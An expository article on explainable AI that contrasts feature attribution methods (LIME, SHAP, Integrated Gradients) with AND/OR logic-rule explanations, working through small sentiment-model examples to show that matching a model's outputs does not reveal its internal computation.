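# Feature attribution and logic-rule explanations: what each claims about a trained model's reasoning, and what the evidence shows

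## Trained models, features and two forms of explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Most of these models are neural networks. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines a network's behaviour by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Even if the trained network is very accurate, a person cannot tell from its parameters why one loan application failed or why one film review counted as positive.

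Two families of methods try to explain a model's prediction by referring to its input. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its share in one prediction. Logic-rule methods produce statements about which parts of the input act together, or about the conditions under which the prediction holds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives two examples of why people want such explanations: a clinician may want to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may want to find the spurious cue behind an error. United States law also requires a lender that turns down a consumer to state its principal reasons. In all of these settings, a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model can do harm.

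### The model as a function of features

Both families of explanation treat a trained model as a function that takes an input and returns one number, the score. If a model produces many numbers, the person explaining it picks one, such as an image classifier's score for "beagle". A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For these models, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes the probability p of one particular token and uses log(p/(1 − p)) as the score, which is above zero exactly when the token is more likely than not.

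A feature is one unit of the input that an explanation refers to: a word, a patch of an image, a column in a table. The model itself need not work with the same units. Networks convert words into long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described each input by the presence or absence of whole words and whole patches. That choice has a price, and they gave an example of it. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tint is in all of them. (Researchers who study the inside of networks also use "feature" for a pattern of neuron activity, which is a different thing.)

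Many methods test what a feature does by removing it and running the model again. A masked input is the original input with some features replaced by a baseline, a value that stands for "absent". With n features there are 2ⁿ masked inputs, including the untouched input and the fully masked one, so two words give four and ten words give 1,024. In an invented example, a sentiment model scores a review, and a score above 0 means "positive". The only features considered are the words "not" and "bad".

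| Words left in place | Words masked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | "not", "bad" | 0 |
| "not" | "bad" | 0 |
| "bad" | "not" | −2 |
| "not", "bad" | none | +1 |

The word "not" has no effect on the score by itself, but adding it to "bad" raises the score from −2 to +1 and decides the outcome. How much "not" matters therefore has no single obvious answer, and much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from how they handle this.

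The table also depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the masked part of the input, since a network cannot run on a sentence with a gap in it. Researchers choose different baselines. Ribeiro and colleagues grayed out image patches. Lou and colleagues replace a word's vector with a fixed one that is supposed to represent a "no-information state". In *Anchors*, a later paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) substitute random words of the same part of speech, which makes the baseline a distribution of values and keeps the sentence coherent. For images, they lay a second picture over the masked area, and they concede that the results are quite unrealistic. A different baseline can change the scores for the same masked words, which can change every explanation computed from those scores.

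All these explanations are post hoc, meaning that someone computes them for an existing model without changing it. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, contrast them with methods that change the architecture or the training to make the model easier for people to read. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is also a claim that needs checking.

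A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. Local explanations are easier to produce but generalise poorly to other inputs. The 2018 paper shows a sentence in which "not" appears to push a sentiment model towards "positive". A reader who applied this to a sentence containing "not good" would expect the opposite of what the model does.

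### One prediction, explained twice

Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, explained a sentiment model's prediction for the sentence "That was not bad" in both ways. The results, without the numbers, look like this:

- As a ranked list of scores: "not" and "bad" come out high.
- As logical relations: "not" together with "bad" comes out high, while "not" without "bad" and "bad" without "not" both come out low.

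From the list of scores a reader can learn which words matter but has no way to tell whether they work separately or only as a pair. The logical relations settle that. (They also show that this model differs from the invented one above, where "bad" has a large effect by itself.)

Schnake and colleagues produce a logical relation with a number attached, which many people would not call a rule. The literature uses "rule" for two quite different objects.

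A logic rule can be a weighted term in a sum. An AND term adds its weight to the score when every word in a set is present, and an OR term adds its weight when at least one is. Lou and colleagues report that for one prompt, the presence of both "strong" and "spatial" adds 0.87 to a language model's score for the next token "variation". For another prompt, the presence of "fly", "airspace" or both lowers the score for "rules" by 0.53. The explanation consists of all these terms, and adding up the ones that apply gives an estimate of the score.

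The other form of explanation is an if-then condition that fixes the prediction, whatever the values of the remaining features. The 2018 paper calls its version an anchor. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". The model has at least a 95% probability of predicting "positive" for a similar sentence that contains both words. In a model of loan defaults, one anchor is that if the applicant's FICO score, a common American credit rating, is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan.

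Weighted terms and if-then rules are easy to confuse. A weighted term contributes a certain amount to a prediction but doesn't determine it alone, since other terms can outweigh it. An if-then rule determines the prediction wherever its condition holds, but it has no weight and implies nothing about inputs where the condition fails. It is therefore a mistake to read "strong AND spatial: +0.87" as "if both words are present, the model will output 'variation'", because the term contributes to that prediction without guaranteeing it.

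If-then explanations came first. By the mid-1990s there was enough work on extracting rules from neural networks for a review article, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Most early methods translated a network piece by piece, writing one or more rules for each unit. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, objected that single units in most networks have no clear meaning, and instead proved rules about the network's inputs and outputs as a whole. One of these rules, for a robot arm mounted on a table, guarantees that the network classifies a position as safe if two joint angles stay below 90.5 and 27.3 degrees. It covers 17.1% of all positions. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a network and built a decision tree that imitated its answers. Attribution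 became the dominant style two decades later. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) brought six existing methods under one additive form and proposed SHAP, whose scores are based on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal effect over all orders of adding features. In 2018 the LIME team returned to if-then rules with Anchors, this time for single predictions.

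### Matching the outputs and describing the computation

Some rules describe what each unit of a network computes, while others, like the ones Thrun proved, describe how the network's outputs relate to its inputs. A rule can describe this input-output behaviour correctly without describing how the network produces it. Most arguments about the value of explanations are about whether an accurate account of a network's behaviour justifies conclusions about its internal workings.

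Output fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. It can be very high. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, built sums of AND and OR terms for image classifiers, language models and a classifier of 3D shapes. With only the 100 largest terms kept for each input, the sums matched the models' scores over all the masked inputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

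An explanation is faithful to the computation if it matches the internal steps by which the model reaches its output. The invented sentiment model shows why this is a separate matter, because at least two programs produce its four scores. One program stores scores of +1 for "not bad" and −2 for "bad", uses the longest match it finds, and returns 0 if it finds none. The other reads from left to right, turns on a switch when it reaches "not", and scores "bad" as +1 if the switch is on and −2 if it is off. A method that uses only the four scores must give both programs the same explanation, so it cannot reveal which one is running. The difference matters when a review contains "not terrible". The program with the switch could extend its general handling of negation to the new word, whereas the other needs a new entry for the phrase.

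According to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture.

Actual networks can also behave identically while computing differently. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, and a plain feed-forward chain built to behave identically to it at a given delay. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The paper also reports on ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run,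 which had 99% accuracy, a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) was enough to carry the answer to a task. In another, which had 97% accuracy, it took five. These two runs do not behave identically, so they are weaker evidence than the constructed pair, but nobody could have guessed the difference in the number of heads from the difference in accuracy.

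This affects how researchers test explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rest on an unstated premise, which they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Models that use the same reasoning process do make the same predictions, since the same computation on the same input gives the same output. But the converse is false for the networks that He and colleagues built, and researchers need the converse to infer that an explanation shows how a model reasons because it matches the model's outputs.

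The word "faithful" adds to the confusion because authors use it both for explanations that reflect a model's computation and for explanations that match its outputs. For Jacovi and Goldberg, a faithful explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process", and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also ties the word to the underlying computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, which is a form of output fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues define the word by the model's behaviour and note that others use "fidelity" as a synonym. Lou and colleagues infer a claim about computation directly from output fidelity, taking the close match on masked inputs as demonstrating that AND and OR terms are "primitive inference patterns" of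 a language model.

Zhang, Ren and Lou argue that these terms belong to the network as a whole, unlike the neurons and circuits that other researchers study, and that the terms recur across different models while individual neurons do not. The terms may therefore describe very well the behaviour that trained networks share, but this doesn't establish which steps produce that behaviour.

Despite that gap, output fidelity is enough for someone who only wants to predict the model's output on inputs much like the tested ones. But someone who asks about a model's "reasoning" usually wants to know what the model relies on, often because the next case will be different. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. Suppose that prior arrests and neighbourhood are correlated in the test cases.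 An explanation that names only arrests could then match every output on those cases even though the model uses neighbourhood, and the defendant would be contesting the wrong reason.

Complete faithfulness is probably an unrealistic goal. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model, and Thrun had remarked two decades earlier that "neural networks are their own best description". Because any shorter account leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. They also insist on separating it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, because a convincing account of the wrong computation may be the worst outcome for the judge.

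Even a perfect account of a model's computation would not, by itself, show how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this point about scientists who train a network on a natural phenomenon and then treat an explanation of the network as a discovery about the phenomenon. A model can predict outcomes accurately through a process different from the one that produces them in nature. Finding out whether it has done so requires theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

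## How feature attribution assigns scores, and what the scores claim

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, write each explanation as a small linear model:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i keeps its value and 0 if the baseline replaces it. The attribution of feature i is φᵢ, and φ₀ is a starting value, normally the output at the baseline. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients share this form but compute the attributions differently. The invented sentiment model from the previous section is small enough to try all three by hand. It scores 0 when neither "not" nor "bad" is present, 0 on "not" alone, −2 on "bad" alone and +1 on "not bad".

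### LIME: a line fitted to masked inputs

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. For a text, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the text (5,000 by default) and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from the presence or absence of each word, and report its coefficients.

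The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

where f(z) is the model's score on a masked copy, D(z) is the distance between that copy and the original, and σ is a width that sets how quickly the weights fall off. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first pick a limited number of words with lasso, a kind of regression that drops weak predictors, and then fit the line to those words only.

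A LIME coefficient is therefore a local estimate of how much a word's presence raises the model's score, taken from the linear model that best fits its behaviour on texts near the one being explained. That can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

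The problem is that the coefficients depend on the width. If the sample contains each of the four versions of "not bad" once, all with the same weight, the coefficients are +1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". (The fitted line then predicts 0.25 for the full review, although the model's score is +1.) *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) gives the default weighting formula for text. Under that formula, the intact review has a weight of 1, a review with one word missing about 0.5, and the empty review about 0.0003. The empty review then has very little effect on the fit, and the coefficients become roughly +3 for "not" and +1 for "bad", so "bad" now counts in favour of a positive prediction instead of against it.

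Both calculations are correct. Adding "bad" to an empty review lowers the score, and adding it to "not" raises it, so the sign of the coefficient depends on which case has more weight. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same reversal with the ordinary word "came", whose coefficient was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

They also proved, reassuringly, that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the word's true coefficient times the number that represents the word in the input. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) likewise showed that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient for linear models, though poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. But few people need LIME to understand a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that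 there may be no faithful linear explanation for models that are strongly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggested showing users how well the linear explanation fits the sampled copies.

### SHAP: an average over orders

SHAP borrows from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how a group of players should divide what they earn together. The features are the players. The payoff v(S) of a set of features S is the model's expected output when only those features have their actual values. A feature's Shapley value is

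φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in payoff when i joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i if someone adds the features in random order.

Two words can be added in two orders. If "not" comes first, it adds 0, and "bad" then adds +1. If "bad" comes first, it adds −2, and "not" then adds +3. The averages are **+1.5 for "not"** and **−0.5 for "bad"**, and their sum is the model's score of +1.

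The exact calculation needs the payoff of all 2ⁿ sets, and Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible beyond 20 features. (For models made of decision trees, a faster exact algorithm exists.) *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* therefore turned the problem into a regression like LIME's, but with weights that make the answer come out as the Shapley values. A masked input that keeps k of the n features has the weight

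(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite for the empty input and the full one, so the line has to pass through both exactly. For "not bad" the attributions must add up to +1, and subject to that they should come as close as possible to the scores of 0 for "not" and −2 for "bad". The solution is again +1.5 and −0.5. In practice the software samples some of the masked inputs and gets an estimate.

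The match with LIME's equal-weight coefficients is a peculiarity of having two features. With three or more, the two calculations generally give different numbers.

### Integrated Gradients: a sum along a path

The gradient of a network with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly. It takes little computation but can miss important features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

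Their solution is to start at the baseline x′, move to the input x in a straight line, and collect the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

A feature's attribution is its distance from the baseline times its average gradient along the line. For the flat function, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so x gets the full attribution of 1. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the change in output, and to use more steps if they don't.

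Unlike SHAP, this method depends on how the model handles partly present features. Suppose a and b are the strengths of "not" and "bad" on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network computes F = −2b + 3ab. This network reproduces all four scores of the sentiment model, and the attributions are still +1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". The network F = −2b + 3a²b reproduces the same four scores, but its attributions are +2 and −1. The two networks differ only on inputs such as a half-strength "not", which cannot occur in a written review.

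The methods can disagree on very simple functions too. If a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

### What "absent" means

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They list the choices that the scores depend on: what counts as an absent feature, what the input is compared with, which path connects the two, which masked inputs count as close, and, in methods that pass a quantity back through a network's layers, which quantity is passed. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

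Changing only the baseline can change a word's score, and even its sign. The example so far compared "not bad" with an empty review, which gave "bad" a score of −0.5. If the baseline is the review "bad" instead, the only difference is the word "not", so "not" gets +3 and "bad" gets 0. If the baseline is "not", "bad" gets +1 and "not" gets 0. The model and its prediction are the same in all three cases, and each score correctly describes a different change.

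The purpose of an explanation sometimes determines which baseline to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) suggest a baseline for an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to do about it. The baseline has the applicant's own age, so all the credit goes to things the applicant can change, such as getting a high school diploma. In other cases, a standard baseline can miss features the network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it shows no objects, but the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero, even if the network recognises a beetle by its blackness.

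SHAP normally averages over many replacement values instead of using a single one, and there are two ways to draw them:

- The marginal version draws the absent features from the data regardless of the values of the present ones. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional version draws them from cases that agree with the present features, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If the features are statistically independent, the marginal and conditional versions give the same scores. Otherwise the scores can differ a lot. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is ½. When both features are 1, the output is 1, and the scores must add up to the difference of ½. The marginal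 version assigns all of it to x₁, while the conditional version assigns ¼ to each feature, because x₂ being 1 implies that x₁ is 1 too.

So the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. Seven of its ten features had no influence on the output, but their conditional scores were still non-zero. They point out that in a fairness audit, such scores could make it look as if a model uses a forbidden feature when it actually ignores it.

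The marginal version has a drawback too, because it can run the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 in Janzing and colleagues' example. With real data, the scores may partly reflect how the model behaves on such combinations. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, defends the conditional version for people who want to know which features carry information about the prediction in the actual population, but thinks neither version is better for every purpose.

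*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* defined SHAP conditionally but then assumed that features are independent to make the calculation practical, which yields the marginal version. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal version has since become dominant in research and in the most common software. It seems the right choice for finding out what a model relies on, because only the marginal version guarantees a score of zero for a feature the model never uses.

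### The axioms and what people read into them

Shapley proved that for any given payoff function, only one way of dividing the total satisfies four conditions, or axioms. These axioms are a large part of SHAP's appeal. Each one guarantees something, but people often think it guarantees more than it does.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the model's output minus its baseline output:

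φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(baseline)

(If the baseline is a distribution, the average output takes the place of f(baseline).) The attributions account for the whole difference, without double counting. But a feature's attribution need not equal the change in output when that feature is removed. In the example, "not" has an attribution of +1.5, but deleting it from "not bad" lowers the score by 3. The attribution of "bad" is −0.5, which suggests the review would look more positive without it, but deleting it lowers the score from +1 to 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cautions more generally that a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature will increase the output. Completeness is also easy to satisfy, since attributions of +100 and −99 would also sum to +1.

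Under the null-feature axiom, φᵢ = 0 if adding feature i never changes the payoff, whatever features are already there. The converse is false, though people often assume that the model ignores any feature with a score of zero. If the model in the example scored −1 on "bad" alone instead of −2, adding "bad" would lower the score by 1 when it came first and raise it by 1 when it came after "not". Its Shapley value would be exactly zero, even though adding it changes the score in both cases. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) describe this as a cancelling effect in *Regional Explanations*. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that a feature that fixes the prediction by itself can also score zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the eligibility criteria "had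 no effect" on a measure of patient survival.

A non-zero score also does not prove that the model used the feature for this input. For example, a lender's model might look at income if the applicant has a job and at savings if the applicant is retired. An employee's savings do not affect the employee's result, but they can still get a non-zero score, because SHAP also averages over masked inputs in which employment status is replaced with "retired". Amoukou and Brunel proved that this happens in models of this kind even when features are independent and the computation is exact, and they found the same weakness in LIME. The score arguably reflects a fact about the model, which is that it would use savings for a different applicant, but most readers will not expect a local explanation to include that.

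The symmetry axiom requires two features to get equal attributions if they are interchangeable, meaning that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither. The converse fails here too, since features that aren't interchangeable can also get equal attributions. Suppose feature A adds 1 to a score by itself, while B and C add 2 together but nothing separately. All three have a Shapley value of 1, so a reader can't tell from the equal scores that B is useless without C. And because the axiom is about payoffs, two features that a model simply adds together can get different scores even when their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues consider this sensible because a value further from its average moves the output further from the average output.

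Linearity is the condition that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. This lets a program explain an ensemble of decision trees by explaining each tree and averaging the results. The explained model can still be nonlinear, though a list of coefficients easily suggests otherwise. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attributions as "a kind of forced linearization" of the function. Bilodeau and colleagues use "linearity" for a related condition: if a model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. In such a model, we can read an attribution as the feature's own contribution. We can't do so in a model with interactions, because part of the output depends on several features jointly.

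What about the proof that only one method satisfies the axioms? Symmetry does much of the work in it. Someone who always added "not" first would get 0 and +1, and someone who always added "bad" first would get +3 for "not" and −2 for "bad". Both results are complete, and it is symmetry that rules them out. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* claimed uniqueness from three properties, none of which was symmetry:

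- Local accuracy is completeness under another name.
- Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets zero.
- Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

Sundararajan and Najmi used a fixed order of this kind to refute the claim. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness when a symmetry condition is added.

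Their more serious objection is that the theorem applies to one payoff function at a time. It does not determine whether to use the marginal or the conditional version, which baseline to choose, or whether a feature that is null for the payoff function is one the model ignores. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the conditional payoffs change when x₂ joins, so giving it ¼ violates no axiom. Integrated Gradients has its own theorem, with the null-feature and symmetry conditions stated for the model's function. Among methods that follow a single path, Integrated Gradients is the only one that treats symmetric features equally. Methods that average over several paths, as Shapley's does, can satisfy the same conditions and give different scores.

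### Two models with identical scores

A second example is a sentiment model with no interaction between words. It adds 1.5 to the score if "not" is present and subtracts 0.5 if "bad" is present.

| Words left in place | Score of the original model | Score of the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | +1.5 |
| "bad" | −2 | −0.5 |
| "not", "bad" | +1 | +1 |

The Shapley values are +1.5 and −0.5 for both models. In the additive model, "not" adds 1.5 with or without "bad". In the original model, it adds either 0 or 3, which average to 1.5. From the scores alone, a reader cannot tell whether "not" reverses the meaning of "bad" or is just a positive word.

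The information is lost when SHAP divides the effect of a combination. *InstaSHAP* (2025) states the general rule that each interaction's value is split equally among its members. The original model's score of +1 consists of −2 from "bad" by itself and +3 that appears only when "not" and "bad" are both present. SHAP gives each word half of the +3, so "not" gets +1.5 and "bad" gets −0.5, and these scores don't show that the +3 required both words.

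For any number t, a model that scores t on "bad", t + 2 on "not", +1 on "not bad" and 0 on the empty review has the same Shapley values as these two models. For a ten-word input, a model gives 1,023 scores besides the one for the fully masked input. SHAP summarises them in ten numbers, so a great many different models must have the same list.

Treating the attributions as predictions can expose the problem. If the original model simply added them, it would score +1.5 on "not" alone and −0.5 on "bad" alone. Its actual scores are 0 and −2, so both predictions are off by 1.5, whereas the predictions for the additive model are exact. But this check takes extra runs of the model, and a ranked list of words does not normally include their results. Completeness guarantees a match only when all the words are present or all are absent.

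Attributions therefore do not determine what a model would do with parts of the input they explain. They are even less informative about the model's internal steps, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function a network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their work had addressed neither how features interact nor the logic a network uses.

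## How interactions are extracted as AND and OR rules, and what they claim

SHAP divides the effect of a combination of features equally among them, which hides whether "not" reverses "bad" or is just a positive word. Interaction methods instead assign each combination its own number.

### The weight of a combination

Let v(S) be the model's score on the masked input that keeps only the features in the set S. The AND interaction of S is

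I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. S has a plus sign, subsets with one feature fewer have a minus sign, subsets with two fewer have a plus sign, and so on. The invented sentiment model scores 0 on the empty review, 0 on "not", −2 on "bad" and +1 on "not bad", so its interactions are:

- I("not") = 0 − 0 = 0
- I("bad") = −2 − 0 = −2
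- I("not", "bad") = 1 − 0 − (−2) + 0 = +3

The alternating signs prevent double counting. With three words a, b and c, the formula starts from v(abc) and subtracts the scores of the three pairs. Each word is in two pairs, so this subtracts its effect twice instead of once, and the formula adds the single-word scores back to correct for this.

The +3 is also the amount by which "not" changes the effect of "bad", from −2 to +1. The model's score for the phrase "not bad" is +1, but the +3 interaction is easy to misread as that score.

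The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity, now called the Harsanyi dividend, in 1963 for players in a cooperative game. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) applied it to deep neural networks (DNNs) in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. In their example, "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down". A network that treats them as a phrase has an interaction for the three words, and masking any one of them removes the interaction's effect.

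In this notation, SHAP's equal division of each interaction among its members is

φᵢ = Σ I(S) / |S|

where the sum runs over every set S that contains feature i. The division gives the Shapley values because, when someone adds features one at a time, the effect of a combination enters the score when its last member arrives. In a random order, every member is equally likely to be last. Unlike the Shapley values, the interactions differ between the two models at the end of the previous section: the additive one has +1.5, −0.5 and 0.

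Other definitions of an interaction give different numbers. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) apply Integrated Gradients twice, the second time to the attributions from the first, to measure how much one feature changes another's attribution. For the network F = −2b + 3ab, where a and b are the strengths of "not" and "bad", their method gives the pair a total of 1.5 instead of 3 and credits the rest to the single words. They also compared two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a language model, predicted "positive" with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network predicted "negative" with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad".

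### Why the weights match every output

Harsanyi's definition has a property that the group behind most of this work, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, calls universal matching. The model's score on any masked input is the sum of all the interactions inside it:

v(S) = Σ I(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, and I(∅) is the score of the fully masked input. For "bad" alone, the sum is −2. For "not bad", it is 0 − 2 + 3 = +1.

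The proof takes a few lines:

1. Replace each I(T) in the sum with its definition. The result is a sum of model scores v(L), where L is a subset of S.
2. Each v(L) occurs once for every set T that contains L and lies inside S. Its sign is plus if T has an even number of features more than L, and minus if the number is odd.
3. If L is S itself, the only such T is S, so v(S) occurs once, with a plus sign.
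4. If L is smaller than S, pick a feature that is in S but not in L. The sets T now form pairs that differ only in this feature. The two sets in a pair have opposite signs, so every v(L) cancels except v(S).

No other AND weights can do this. The score of the fully masked input fixes I(∅), the single-word scores then fix the single-word weights, the two-word scores fix the pair weights, and so on. The 2ⁿ scores and the 2ⁿ weights therefore determine each other.

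Ren and colleagues say the exact match guarantees that a graph of these interactions encodes "the same logic" as the network. But the match follows from arithmetic alone, so it also holds for an untrained network or a table of random numbers. Any evidence that the interaction weights reveal something about a trained model has to come from something other than the match.

### OR rules

Sometimes one word has the same effect on a model's output as several words together. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Suppose a model scores −2 if "boring", "disappointing" or both are present, and 0 otherwise. AND rules need three weights to describe this, with −2 for each word and +2 for the pair to correct the double counting. A single OR rule with a weight of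 −2 describes the same behaviour.

The OR interaction of a non-empty set S is

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N ∖ T)

where N is the set of all features and T again runs over the subsets of S. This formula uses the scores that remain after masking T, whereas the AND formula uses the scores with only T left in place. In the example, it gives 0 to each word and −2 to the pair. OR weights also match every score exactly. To get the score of a masked input, start with the score of the fully masked one and add the weight of every set that still has at least one feature in place. Li and Zhang proved that no other OR weights do this.

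Including OR rules can shorten the list of rules needed to describe a function. AND rules alone can represent the same functions, since "a or b" equals a + b − ab when a and b are 0 or 1. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives a function of five on-off features that takes four rules if one rule is an OR rule and six if all are AND rules.

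For other functions, OR rules make the list longer. The "not bad" model needs two AND weights (−2 for "bad" and +3 for the pair) but three OR weights (+3 for "not", +1 for "bad" and −3 for the pair). Both lists reproduce the model's output exactly, so someone has to choose how much of the output to describe with each kind of rule.

### Extracting a short list

Zhang's group leaves that decision to an optimisation that looks for short explanations:

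1. Choose n features and a baseline, and run the model on all 2ⁿ masked inputs.
2. Split each score v(T) into an AND part, ½v(T) + γ(T), and an OR part, ½v(T) − γ(T). Each masked input has its own adjustable number γ(T).
3. Calculate AND weights from the AND parts and OR weights from the OR parts. Adjust the numbers γ(T) until the sum of the absolute values of all the weights is as small as possible.
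4. During this search, treat a small part of each score as noise and leave it out of the weights.
5. Keep the weights above a threshold, such as 5% of the largest one, and drop the rest.

Before the removal of noise and small weights, the match is exact whatever the numbers γ(T) are, because the two parts always add up to the original score. The choice affects only the weights. For the "boring" model, the absolute weights add up to 6 with AND rules alone and to 2 with the OR rule, so the procedure should find the OR rule. For "not bad", the total is 5 with AND rules and 7 with OR rules. (A mixture of −2 for "not OR bad", +2 for "not" and +1 for "not AND bad" also reaches 5, so the smallest total does not always single out one explanation.)

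Chen and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, saying that people usually regard the simplest explanation as the most faithful. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between descriptions of the same behaviour, but it is an assumption that the simplest one describes the network's computation. Ordinary training adjusts a network to produce good outputs, whether or not it computes them with a short list of rules.

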